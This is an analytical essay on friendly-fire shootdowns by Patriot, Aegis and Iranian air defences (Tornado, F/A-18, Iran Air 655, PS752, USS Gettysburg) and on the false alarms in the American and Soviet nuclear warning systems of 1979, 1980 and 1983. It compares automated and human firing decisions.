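American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of those successful and the ninth probably successful. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that crews did not engage another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were expected to land. The other two engagements were against the Tornado and the F/A-18, and the Army considered the resulting friendly-fire rate of 18% unacceptable.

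Eleven cases are too few to show how often Patriot would hit friendly aircraft in another war. If each engagement had the same independent chance of being friendly fire, two in eleven would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%, at 95% confidence. The cases were not independent, since commanders changed their procedures after the first. Luck also affected the count. If White had been flying somewhere else, the crew and the machine could have made the same mistake and fired at the same false track without hitting anything, and the rate would have been 9%.

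The error rate also depends on the denominator. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down about one aircraft for every 20,000, which may sound like a small risk to a pilot. The 18% is more relevant to someone asking how far to trust Patriot's decision to fire. Both figures describe the same events, but they differ so much because hostile missiles were so rare, which is the base-rate problem. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to 1.

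The small number of accidents matters much less for learning how they happened. Even a single case can show that an order to prepare may cause a missile to launch, or that a pilot may not know his transponder is not working.

### What the investigators blamed

Central Command blamed the loss of the Tornado on the aircraft's failed transponder. Its investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had fired "in perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board listed eight contributory factors without ranking them.

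The Defense Science Board examined both losses and also started with IFF. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had ever been determined enough to fix it. The batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could be expected to kill someone. The board's second complaint was that the air defence systems did not share a common picture of the sky, which could leave a battery largely on its own. Its third was that Patriot's largely automatic operation, and the training for it, suited a heavy missile attack, which did not happen.

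According to an Army briefing that Government Executive obtained, so many radars had challenged the aircraft in earlier exercises that the aircraft's transponders became overloaded. Patriot officers had also spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track ordinary aircraft had weakened.

The Army Research Laboratory began its own assessment after Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air defence branch, asked for help with what he saw as a lack of vigilance among operators. Hawley and his colleagues spent much of 2004 reading the investigation files, interviewing people and watching crews train. They traced the accidents to the designers' decision, years earlier, to automate whatever they could and leave the rest to the operators. Hawley quotes the Army's board of inquiry, which found that the training emphasised "rote drills"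 over judgement, and that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Inexperienced people often held the most important positions.

The laboratory's most important finding for testing is that a series of operational tests before the war had already shown the misclassification problem, in which Patriot could confuse one kind of track with another. The developers did not fully fix this in later software, and the crews' training did not cover it. Everyone assumed that operators would catch the errors, but no test checked whether they could.

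Each of these explanations fits one accident better than the other. The RAF board states that a working Mode 4 reply would have saved the Tornado. It might not have saved the F/A-18, because the batteries were responding to a false ballistic missile track, and crews presume that ballistic missiles are hostile. Missing communications equipment isolated the crew that shot down the Tornado, but the order that led to the loss of the F/A-18 came from the battalion's own command post. The automatic mode has few points at which a person can control it, which explains the F/A-18 accident well but the Tornado accident poorly, because the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute in which it could have held fire.

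Training and misplaced trust bear on both accidents, which makes them the best general explanation. They are also the easiest explanation to give afterwards, since better training could have prevented almost any accident. The number of reports supporting this explanation should not count as extra evidence, because much of the published case for it comes from Hawley and his team. The Defense Science Board and the RAF board are more independent sources, and both also criticised how crews had learned to rely on the system.

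CNA, a research organisation that works for the U.S. Navy, cites the F/A-18 shootdown as one example of fallible human judgement (CNA, 2018). It argues that putting a person at the trigger will not eliminate mistaken attacks, and that commanders do better to move important decisions to an earlier, calmer stage. The Tornado case supports this, because people could have narrowed the missile criteria, planned a safer route and loaded the Mode 1 codes before the aircraft took off, when nobody was under time pressure.

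### The reprimand

The Army's board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case because he had not stopped the engagement. It held that he had enough evidence to abort the interceptors after launch. Hawley thinks the board judged him in hindsight. The crews in both accidents had done what the Army taught them and their commanders encouraged. Hawley also doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18.

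Hawley is more convincing than the board on the charge it made. The director had not meant to fire. In the seconds after launch, he would have had to realise that his order had set off an engagement, conclude that the missile on the screen was false, and get an abort order to the battery. Hawley's objection is weaker on the order itself, since Central Command found that procedures had been broken before the launch, and knowing which mode the batteries were in was arguably part of the director's job. Even so, a reprimand would have left the next director with the same controls. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that White's father, a former combat pilot, did not want anyone punished.

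### When a crew adds nothing

Hawley concludes more broadly that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He reasons that a person controls a machine only if they would sometimes act differently from it for good reason. A crew that approves every recommendation because it can't tell good ones from bad ones launches the same missiles the system would launch on its own. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it themselves.

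In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he wrote that poor training combined with extensive automation "can" have this result. By 2017 he had dropped the "can". That slightly overstates the case, because even a poorly trained crew can prevent a shot in semi-automatic mode by hesitating. But his argument describes the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado well, since they could refuse to fire but had been given almost no basis for doing so.

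It also complicates Hawley's own remedy, which is to give crews real expertise. That expertise takes years to build, and he admits he is no longer sure what adequate training for this work would be. People are bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in correctly within seconds, and he calls it unreasonable in many respects to expect them to do so reliably. If he is right, training would reduce the problem but not remove it.

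### What changed, and whether it helped

After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the first response was to require Air Force approval for every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. Ballistic missile attacks are often over too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of the fight. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the rule was never tested against an attack.

The Army then replaced the standby arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe, which prevents the system from engaging a track until an operator explicitly agrees. It has the same effect as putting the launchers on standby, but an order to ready them is no longer dangerous. This remedy most directly addresses Hawley's version of the F/A-18 accident. The British recommended changing the Tornado's equipment so that every kind of IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning. They also recommended testing IFF by radio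 challenge after each take-off.

Training changed less. Instructors added scenarios based on the 2003 accidents and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but the courses did not get much longer. Hawley's team demonstrated a more demanding method, built around practice on hard cases with expert instructors, and reported good results. Units bought the extra training equipment but hardly adopted the teaching method. Soldiers also continued to change jobs before they became proficient.

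The Army's own trials provide the best evidence of whether all this worked, and the results are discouraging. In 2006 the Army tested a major software update meant to correct many of the failings seen in Iraq, along with a new command centre to give crews a better picture of the sky. Hawley, whose team took part, writes that friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still "all-too-frequent". The crews were poorly prepared, and the organisers rewrote some of the events to work around this, so it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to the software. The request to release the update to units mostly ignored the problems with crew performance. The Pentagon's director of operational testing later said that Patriot had come to need more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly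 when events departed from the script.

The rules for using automatic mode have changed too. Brookings describes a later Army manual that allows crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. Crews may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically use automatic. The manual-only rule would not have covered the F/A-18 or the Tornado, because the computer had classified the F/A-18's track as a ballistic missile and the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

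## Aircraft shot down by crews who made the decision themselves

The Army's manual-only rule for aircraft is based on the assumption that a person who decides on each shot will catch errors that the machine would let through. Three accidents in which a person chose to fire test this assumption. In 1988 an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, in 2020 an Iranian missile crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner, and in 2024 another American cruiser shot down a fighter from the aircraft carrier it was protecting. The machine's information was mostly right in 1988 and wrong or missing in the two later cases.

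### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the Aegis system, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz on the morning of 3 July 1988 when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The crew mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter and hit it with two missiles seven minutes after takeoff, killing 290 people.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and his findings form the core of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He could compare the crew's testimony with tapes of second-by-second data from the ship's radar and computers. The tapes did not record what the captain and his air-warfare adviser displayed on their own consoles, so what they were looking at is known only from testimony.

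The table combines the recorded data with the main events in the control room. Times are GMT, and a nautical mile is 1.85 km.

| Time | Range (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude | In the control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Just after take-off | Radar detects the aircraft; an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | The identification supervisor reports a military IFF code, and others repeat "F-14" |
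| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles; one officer calls out that this may be a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 ft | The captain holds fire and orders more warnings |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Warnings go unanswered; reports of a descent soon reach the captain |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 ft | Two missiles leave the ship |

The aircraft climbed the whole way, but the crew of *Vincennes* afterwards reported to headquarters that it had been at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots. The tapes showed a speed of about 385 knots.

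The F-14 identification came from one stray signal. Airliners reply to IFF challenges with a Mode III code, while Mode II is military. The identification supervisor saw a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. His set received replies from a fixed area that did not follow the aircraft, and he left it near Bandar Abbas, also a military airfield, for almost 90 seconds after the airliner took off. Atmospheric conditions that day were carrying radar and IFF signals unusually far, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The Aegis computers never attached the code to the airliner's track, and a second operator who repeated the challenge got only Mode III.

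The crew also had a timetable, which the supervisor checked when the track appeared, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. Fogarty thought the pilot didn't answer the warnings because he was probably too busy with his climb and with air traffic control to monitor the civilian distress frequency. The warnings also didn't make clear which aircraft the ship was calling.

### A climbing aircraft that the crew reported as descending

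Most of the reports that the airliner was descending came from the tactical information coordinator, an operator who passed details of air tracks to the captain's team over an internal voice circuit. The altitudes on that circuit were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away. The coordinator then repeatedly reported that it was descending, and towards the end he was shouting. Three others supported his account, but Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unclear whether they had reached that view independently.

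Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief. The coordinator was sure an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking aircraft would probably be descending. This explanation is plausible, but the two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and it could explain almost any mistake that fits what a person expected.

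Fogarty also allowed that the coordinator may simply have read out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes, or confused the two figures on his own screen. The numbers fit this rather well. The last correct altitude on the circuit was about 11,000 feet, and from 11 miles onwards the coordinator gave a report at every mile. "11, 10, 9" would sound like an aircraft losing 1,000 feet per mile, which is exactly the rate of descent he was reporting, according to General George Crist, the head of U.S. Central Command. Both explanations could be true, since a slip could have started the false report and the crew's expectations could have stopped anyone from questioning it.

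Some of the false data probably came from crew members' later memories. One operator testified that he could not get the figure of 7,800 feet out of his mind. Fogarty traced another crew member's memory of the same figure to the altitude of the falling wreck 33 seconds after the first missile hit, too late to have influenced the decision to fire.

The crew's figure of 445 knots may have been the speed of a different aircraft. The system had first given the airliner the track number 4474 and then changed it to 4131. At 06:52 an operator called up 4474 again for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. The similarity between the two speeds may be a coincidence. Fogarty found that no other aircraft shared the number 4131, but he drew no connection between the old number and the crew's figure.

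The captain's air-warfare adviser could have corrected the error, whatever its cause, with a glance at the readout in front of him, which would have shown the airliner climbing. He passed on the reports without checking because he trusted the people making them. The large displays that the captain used could not show altitude.

### Four minutes, two approvals and another ship

Captain Will Rogers first learned of the aircraft about 3 minutes 40 seconds before he decided to fire. For most of that time, he was watching the gunboats. One of his two guns had jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and equipment fell from the desks. Crist estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

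Rogers had meant to fire at 20 miles but waited until about 10, because the ship had detected no radar signals that matched a fighter. At the airliner's speed, the delay gave him roughly another minute and a half. He could have used the time for a second check, but he mostly received more reports over the same voice circuit.

Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the American task force in the Gulf, also agreed to the shot and told Rogers to warn the aircraft first. But Less had no usable live data link to the ship and could not verify its crew's reports, so he based his approval on their identification of the aircraft as an F-14.

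About 18 miles away, the frigate USS *Sides* was following the same aircraft. Two people aboard later recalled judging it to be a scheduled flight of the kind that ships' crews associated with the pilgrimage to Mecca. Their captain considered it no threat, partly because no radar signals matched a fighter and partly because he doubted an F-14's ability to attack ships. The U.S. Department of Defense timeline does not record anyone passing this judgement to *Vincennes*. *Sides* had an easier decision because it was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading towards it. Still, the judgement made aboard *Sides* shows that people could identify the airliner correctly with the sensors of the day.

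The crew of *Vincennes* had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the holiday weekend, and F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. But those figures were a poor guide to whether an aircraft climbing along a civilian airway was military, because ships rarely had reason to challenge airliners. Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that Sunday.

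### The verdict on the captain of the Vincennes

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and recommended no discipline for anyone. He also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from his computers. Crist sent the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure for not verifying what he passed on. The Secretary of Defense withdrew the letter on Crowe's recommendation.

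Crist and Crowe also disagreed about whether the false descent mattered. Crist thought the last report of the descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted this, because an attacker at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have hit the ship. Crist has the better case, because Rogers listed the descent among his reasons for firing and Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was harmless.

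Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to link the aircraft to the gunboats "until proved otherwise". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, he also told reporters that the captain never received clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. Crowe's standard sets a very low threshold for firing. If a hit on the cruiser would have killed as many people as the airliner carried, the formula for weighing the two errors would require at least a 50% probability that the aircraft was hostile. Under Crowe's standard, a crew can target an aircraft simply because it hasn't been shown to be harmless, and an airliner whose pilot doesn't hear the warnings has few ways to show that.

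### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, with Iran's air defences on high alert, an Iranian crew fired two missiles at a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Under international rules, Iran led the investigation because the aircraft came down on its territory. In their final report, published in March 2021, the investigators concluded that an air defence unit had misidentified the airliner and that the layers of protection had failed because of "an unanticipated error in threat identifications" (quoted in Flight Safety Foundation's *Mistaken Identity*).

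By Iran's account, soldiers had moved the launcher about 100 metres at 04:54 that morning, and afterwards its radar was misaligned by 105 degrees. An earlier factual report gave 107 degrees, according to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020). The airliner was climbing away from the airport, but it appeared to the operator to be flying towards Tehran from the southwest.

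The launcher became operational at about 06:07, and the airliner began its take-off run at 06:11. FlightGlobal reports that the first missile left shortly before 06:15, less than four minutes after the take-off run began. The operator had only part of this time to decide, because the aircraft first had to climb into the radar's view.

Iran's procedure required the operator to contact a coordination centre, verify the target and wait for approval, but he fired without receiving it. The missing reply mattered because the launcher's radar could not show that it was misaligned, while people elsewhere knew about the flight. According to AIN, air defence coordinators had cleared its departure. FlightGlobal adds that the military had the flight plan and that the civil-military coordination centre was receiving civilian radar data. The aircraft's transponder was also working. Approval was apparently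 required only by instruction, since the operator was able to launch without it.

Canada, which lost citizens on the flight, appointed its own forensic team. The team accepted that the Iranian unit fired the missiles but rejected Iran's focus on the operator. Its report, *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, concludes that the unit's commanders should have noticed such a large error, and that the shootdown would not have happened if command and control had worked properly. The team reasoned that earlier departures from the same airport would also have appeared to come from the wrong direction. Because the operator had to consult his superiors to distinguish airliners from hostile targets, the team thought it very likely that they had discussed some of those flights.

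That argument depends on when the launcher was switched on. Iran says it was on standby until 06:07. If its radar was off until then, the crew had only about eight minutes of misaligned data before firing, and few other flights to compare the track with. If the radar was on from 04:54, the crew and their superiors had about 80 minutes to notice that something was wrong. *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of the Canadian report, calls Iran's claim unsubstantiated and says Iran never documented what the crew did during the claimed standby period. It also doubts that a unit on high alert would have been left inactive for so long.

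Canada could not settle the matter itself. Its safety board had only an expert who could review the factual information Iran released, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation A20F0002*. The Canadian forensic team therefore relied heavily on Iran's statements and on what air defence units normally do. Its findings are good evidence that Iran's explanation has gaps, but weaker evidence of what happened between the operator and his superiors. IranWire reports that Ukraine's foreign minister called Iran's final report "deceitful", while Canadian ministers called it "incomplete". The Canadian findings support "incomplete" better than "deceitful".

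### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the ships around the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had launched drones and anti-ship missiles at the group a few hours after American aircraft attacked them. Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December, *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18 fighters that were returning to the carrier. The two crew members in the first fighter ejected before a missile hit it, and both survived. The
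 crew of the second accelerated, and the missile fired at them passed one or two aircraft lengths behind.

The Navy released its investigation a year later. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes many of its findings on the equipment. The cruiser's IFF had been failing intermittently in several ways, and the people on duty did not know it was not working that night. Link 16, the data link ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks. The ship had kept its radar coverage reduced until shortly before the shooting so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was having problems too.

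The crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed. Commanders had reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships, which surprised the cruiser's captain, and some radio messages from returning aircraft went unacknowledged. According to Marine Corps Times, someone had tagged the two fighters as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. The crew mistook the first fighter for an anti-ship cruise missile.

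*Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had rejoined it three days earlier. It took no part in planning the American attack that day. One official in the group told investigators that joint exercises were so rushed that crews moved on to the next item without fixing what had gone wrong.

The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, between 23:25 and 23:26. At 23:25, a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly markings on what the crew had labelled a cruise missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain still gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The delay did not cause the second launch, which came too soon for most orders to have prevented it. But the cruiser had also targeted a third F/A-18, and during those minutes no one in higher command had ordered the crew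 not to fire on it.

### A captain at fault and a fault across the fleet

The investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent". They acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had left him with a poor understanding of the situation and a team that could not correct it. The Navy had relieved him of command in January 2025. It later found that the fault in how IFF worked with the ship's other systems affected ships across the fleet. It has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software since the shootdown.

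The finding against the captain is partly fair. The IFF had been failing for weeks, so he and his officers had reason to give little weight to a missing friendly reply, and they could have asked the carrier which aircraft were still in the air. But another captain would have had the same faulty software, and might also have had a team that didn't know the IFF was down. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's poor equipment and inexperience.

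U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives a narrower explanation. Its summary lists too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and too little "forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser did not challenge a bad decision firmly enough. It does not mention the IFF or the data link. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials also stressed that all four accidents on the carrier group's deployment were preventable. The shootdown probably was, but much of what could have prevented it would have had to be done before the crew went on watch.

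The two American verdicts are hard to reconcile. The military cleared the captain of *Vincennes*, which had correct altitude data, but the Navy blamed the captain of *Gettysburg*, which had faulty identification equipment. The main difference is the standard investigators applied. In 1988, they asked whether the decision was reasonable given what Rogers had been told. In the later case, they judged it against "the totality of information available" to the captain. Rogers would probably have failed that test, since the airliner's true altitude was on a screen close to him, and the captain of *Gettysburg* would have had a better chance of being cleared under the 1988 standard.

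### The F-15Es lost in Kuwait

The United States lost three F-15E fighters in Kuwait in March 2026, and press reports attributed the losses to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. If the reports are right, this was another case in which a person chose to fire. Press reports cannot establish what the pilot's sensors showed, whether anyone had cleared him to fire, or whether software contributed to the identification of the aircraft. Without evidence that software contributed, there are no grounds for calling the incident a failure of artificial intelligence.

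First accounts of such events can be badly wrong, even when they come from senior officers. Crowe initially said that Iran Air 655 was diving, was flying at more than 500 miles an hour and was outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty's findings contradicted all three claims, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### Comparing the decisions

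The table covers the three cases with published investigations. For Flight 752, the entries follow Iran's account, parts of which Canada disputes.

| Case | Time available | Was the machine's data correct? | Safeguard that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | About 3 min 40 s from the captain's first warning; under a minute for the final decision | Mostly. Altitude and speed were right, but a separate indicator showed a stray military code | Nobody checked spoken reports against the console, and the superior who agreed had no independent data |
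| Flight 752, 2020 | Less than 4 min from the start of the take-off run to launch | No. The radar was misaligned by 105 degrees | The operator fired without the required approval |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Two launches within about a minute, after weeks of known equipment faults | No. IFF and the data link were unreliable, and the system showed the fighters as unknown | Nobody confirmed which friendly aircraft were still flying, and the crew did not stop the captain |

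Rogers waited and still fired, so extra time alone did not help him. The Iranian operator needed a reply from someone who could see the flight plan, the crew of *Gettysburg* needed a current list of returning aircraft, and the Patriot crew in the Tornado case needed contact with its headquarters.

An automatic system might not have done better. A launcher using data from the same misaligned radar would have detected the same threat as the Iranian operator. An automatic Aegis system without working IFF could also have fired at the F/A-18s. *Vincennes* is the best case for relying on the machine, because the Aegis data were correct. But they showed an unidentified aircraft approaching without answering, and Crowe pointed out that Aegis was never supposed to identify types of aircraft. Whether an automatic system fired would have depended on the rules that people had entered beforehand.

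These cases show that a human decision is not enough to prevent such errors, but they cannot show how often it does prevent them. Investigators examined these crews because the crews had fired at the wrong aircraft. If Rogers had looked at the altitude and held fire, Flight 655 would have landed in Dubai and there would have been no inquiry. Any error rate would have to include encounters such as the 150 challenges in the month before the shootdown and the many Red Sea engagements against real missiles and drones.

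Accident reports alone cannot establish that stress or haste caused the crews' mistakes, because crews who correctly fire or hold fire may be just as stressed and hurried. Researchers would have to compare them with crews who made mistakes.

Choosing cases in which crews shot down harmless aircraft also leaves out the opposite error, failing to fire on a real attacker. In May 1987, an Iraqi attack hit the American frigate USS *Stark* by mistake, and the United States then told its captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Rogers had that attack in mind fourteen months later, when his ship shot down Flight 655. A rule that would have saved Flight 655 might have led to deaths on another ship, so a fair comparison between human and automatic firing would have to count both kinds of error on the same set of tracks.

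## False alarms of nuclear attack

Crews who rightly hold fire seldom leave a public record. The false alarms in the American nuclear warning system in 1979 and 1980 are a partial exception, because they led to a Senate investigation and secret memos to the president, many of which are now declassified. Computers showed a Soviet attack, and officers who had a few minutes to judge the warning correctly concluded that there was none.

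### From detection to the president

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, used two kinds of sensor to assess warnings of attack. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, call the use of both kinds a critical design feature. The sensors respond to different physical effects, so whatever causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause a matching one in the other.

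An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the early northern radars gave about 15. One 1960s radar system gave only three to seven minutes of warning of missiles fired by submarines near the coast. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that the president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

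Four command posts compared the data by telephone: NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre, its alternate, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Duty officers began with a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior officers, who could order steps to protect the forces. Only a "missile attack conference" included the president.

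In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 147 display conferences about possible threats to North America, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. Four alarms went as far as a threat assessment conference. By October 1980, no real warning had led to a missile attack conference, although President Carter had taken part in a rehearsal of one in 1977 (National Security Archive, 2024).

Faulty data caused two of the four threat assessment conferences, and real objects caused the others. On 3 October 1979, a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took the call at four in the morning and wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980, Soviet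 forces launched four missiles in a training exercise. Odom reported to Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

### The test data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. SAC and the Pentagon received the same picture. The false warning came from software that simulated a Soviet attack for a test.

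Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that working satellites showed no launches and that radars detected no missiles from submarines. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded an account that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for Carter. Brown said the threat assessment conference had ruled out an attack less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. The two figures may measure slightly different intervals.

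Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Brown told Carter in a top-secret memo that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert of any nuclear force. Popular accounts contradict this. The Union of Concerned Scientists says missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the Arms Control Association says both forces were on "full alert". Brown had an interest in giving a reassuring account, but his memo is still better evidence than later retellings. The Union of Concerned Scientists also says leaders decided against retaliation, although the conference that would have put that choice to the president never met.

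Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. According to the National Security Archive, the test software's output had "inexplicably" passed into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could replicate the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but was refused for lack of funds.

Brown assured Carter that new restrictions on connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Less than four months later, test data entered the system as real on two consecutive days. On 5 March 1980 a radar's computer matched a simulated target to a real one, and on 6 March an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). Officers recognised both errors at once, helped on the second day by 72 hours' notice of the test and an open voice line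 to everyone involved.

### The faulty circuit of June 1980

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In May and June 1980, a faulty 46-cent circuit replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

On 28 May the false numbers lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on them. The 3 June alarm lasted half an hour. This timeline comes from Brown's account to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

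| Time after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 min | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 min | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 min | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 min | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer convenes a display conference |
| Shortly afterwards | The display shows 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already |
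| 32 min | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 min | SAC ends its alert |

The officers had several reasons to disbelieve the numbers. Neither the satellites nor the radars had detected a launch, the command posts had different totals, and the sequence made no sense as an attack. NORAD's own screens were clear because they received their data by another route. But NORAD had no display of the data it was sending to others, which made the source of the error harder to find.

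Hart and Goldwater found that the Pentagon's duty officer had called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under standing procedure, the conference also prompted the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

Engineers then installed software to catch the error if it recurred and ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June the false numbers returned, the new software failed to stop them, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD quickly dismissed the warning, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) confirms that this alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference.

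Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real warning. SAC also changed its procedure so that, under most conditions, its duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. This would prevent some false alarms, but in a real attack it could use up time that the bombers needed to escape.

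### The call to Brzezinski

According to Gates, Brzezinski said that Odom woke him at three in the morning to report that the Soviets had launched 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, but the Arms Control Association dates them to 3 June 1980. June fits better in some respects. The alarm that day began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, while UPI (2019) puts the November alarm at 3 a.m. in Colorado, or 5 a.m. in Washington. The figure of 2,200 also looks like the output of a circuit that turned zeros into 2s. But Gates blamed an exercise tape, which was the cause of the November alarm, so he may have combined the two events.

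Officers doubted the warning within minutes on both dates. The claim that Carter was about to be woken rests on one man's memory, retold by another. Even if the claim is accurate, neither alarm led to a call to the president, which would have been the start of a launch decision.

### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 is much less well documented. Most of the story comes from later recollections, above all those of Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a satellite warning centre near Moscow. The system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors within minutes that it was a false alarm, before ground radars could have confirmed or ruled out an attack. He later said that he did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he distrusted the new system. The radars detected no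 missiles, and the usual explanation is that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for engine heat.

Petrov had no authority to launch anything, although popular accounts sometimes describe him as refusing to launch. His job was to assess and report the warning, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported it as real. They might have waited for data from their radars, as the Americans relied on theirs.

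On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a large rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, but its early flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the warning had not reached the radar crews. The alarm ended when radar tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that, during the alarm, he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable link to his commanders, for the first time.

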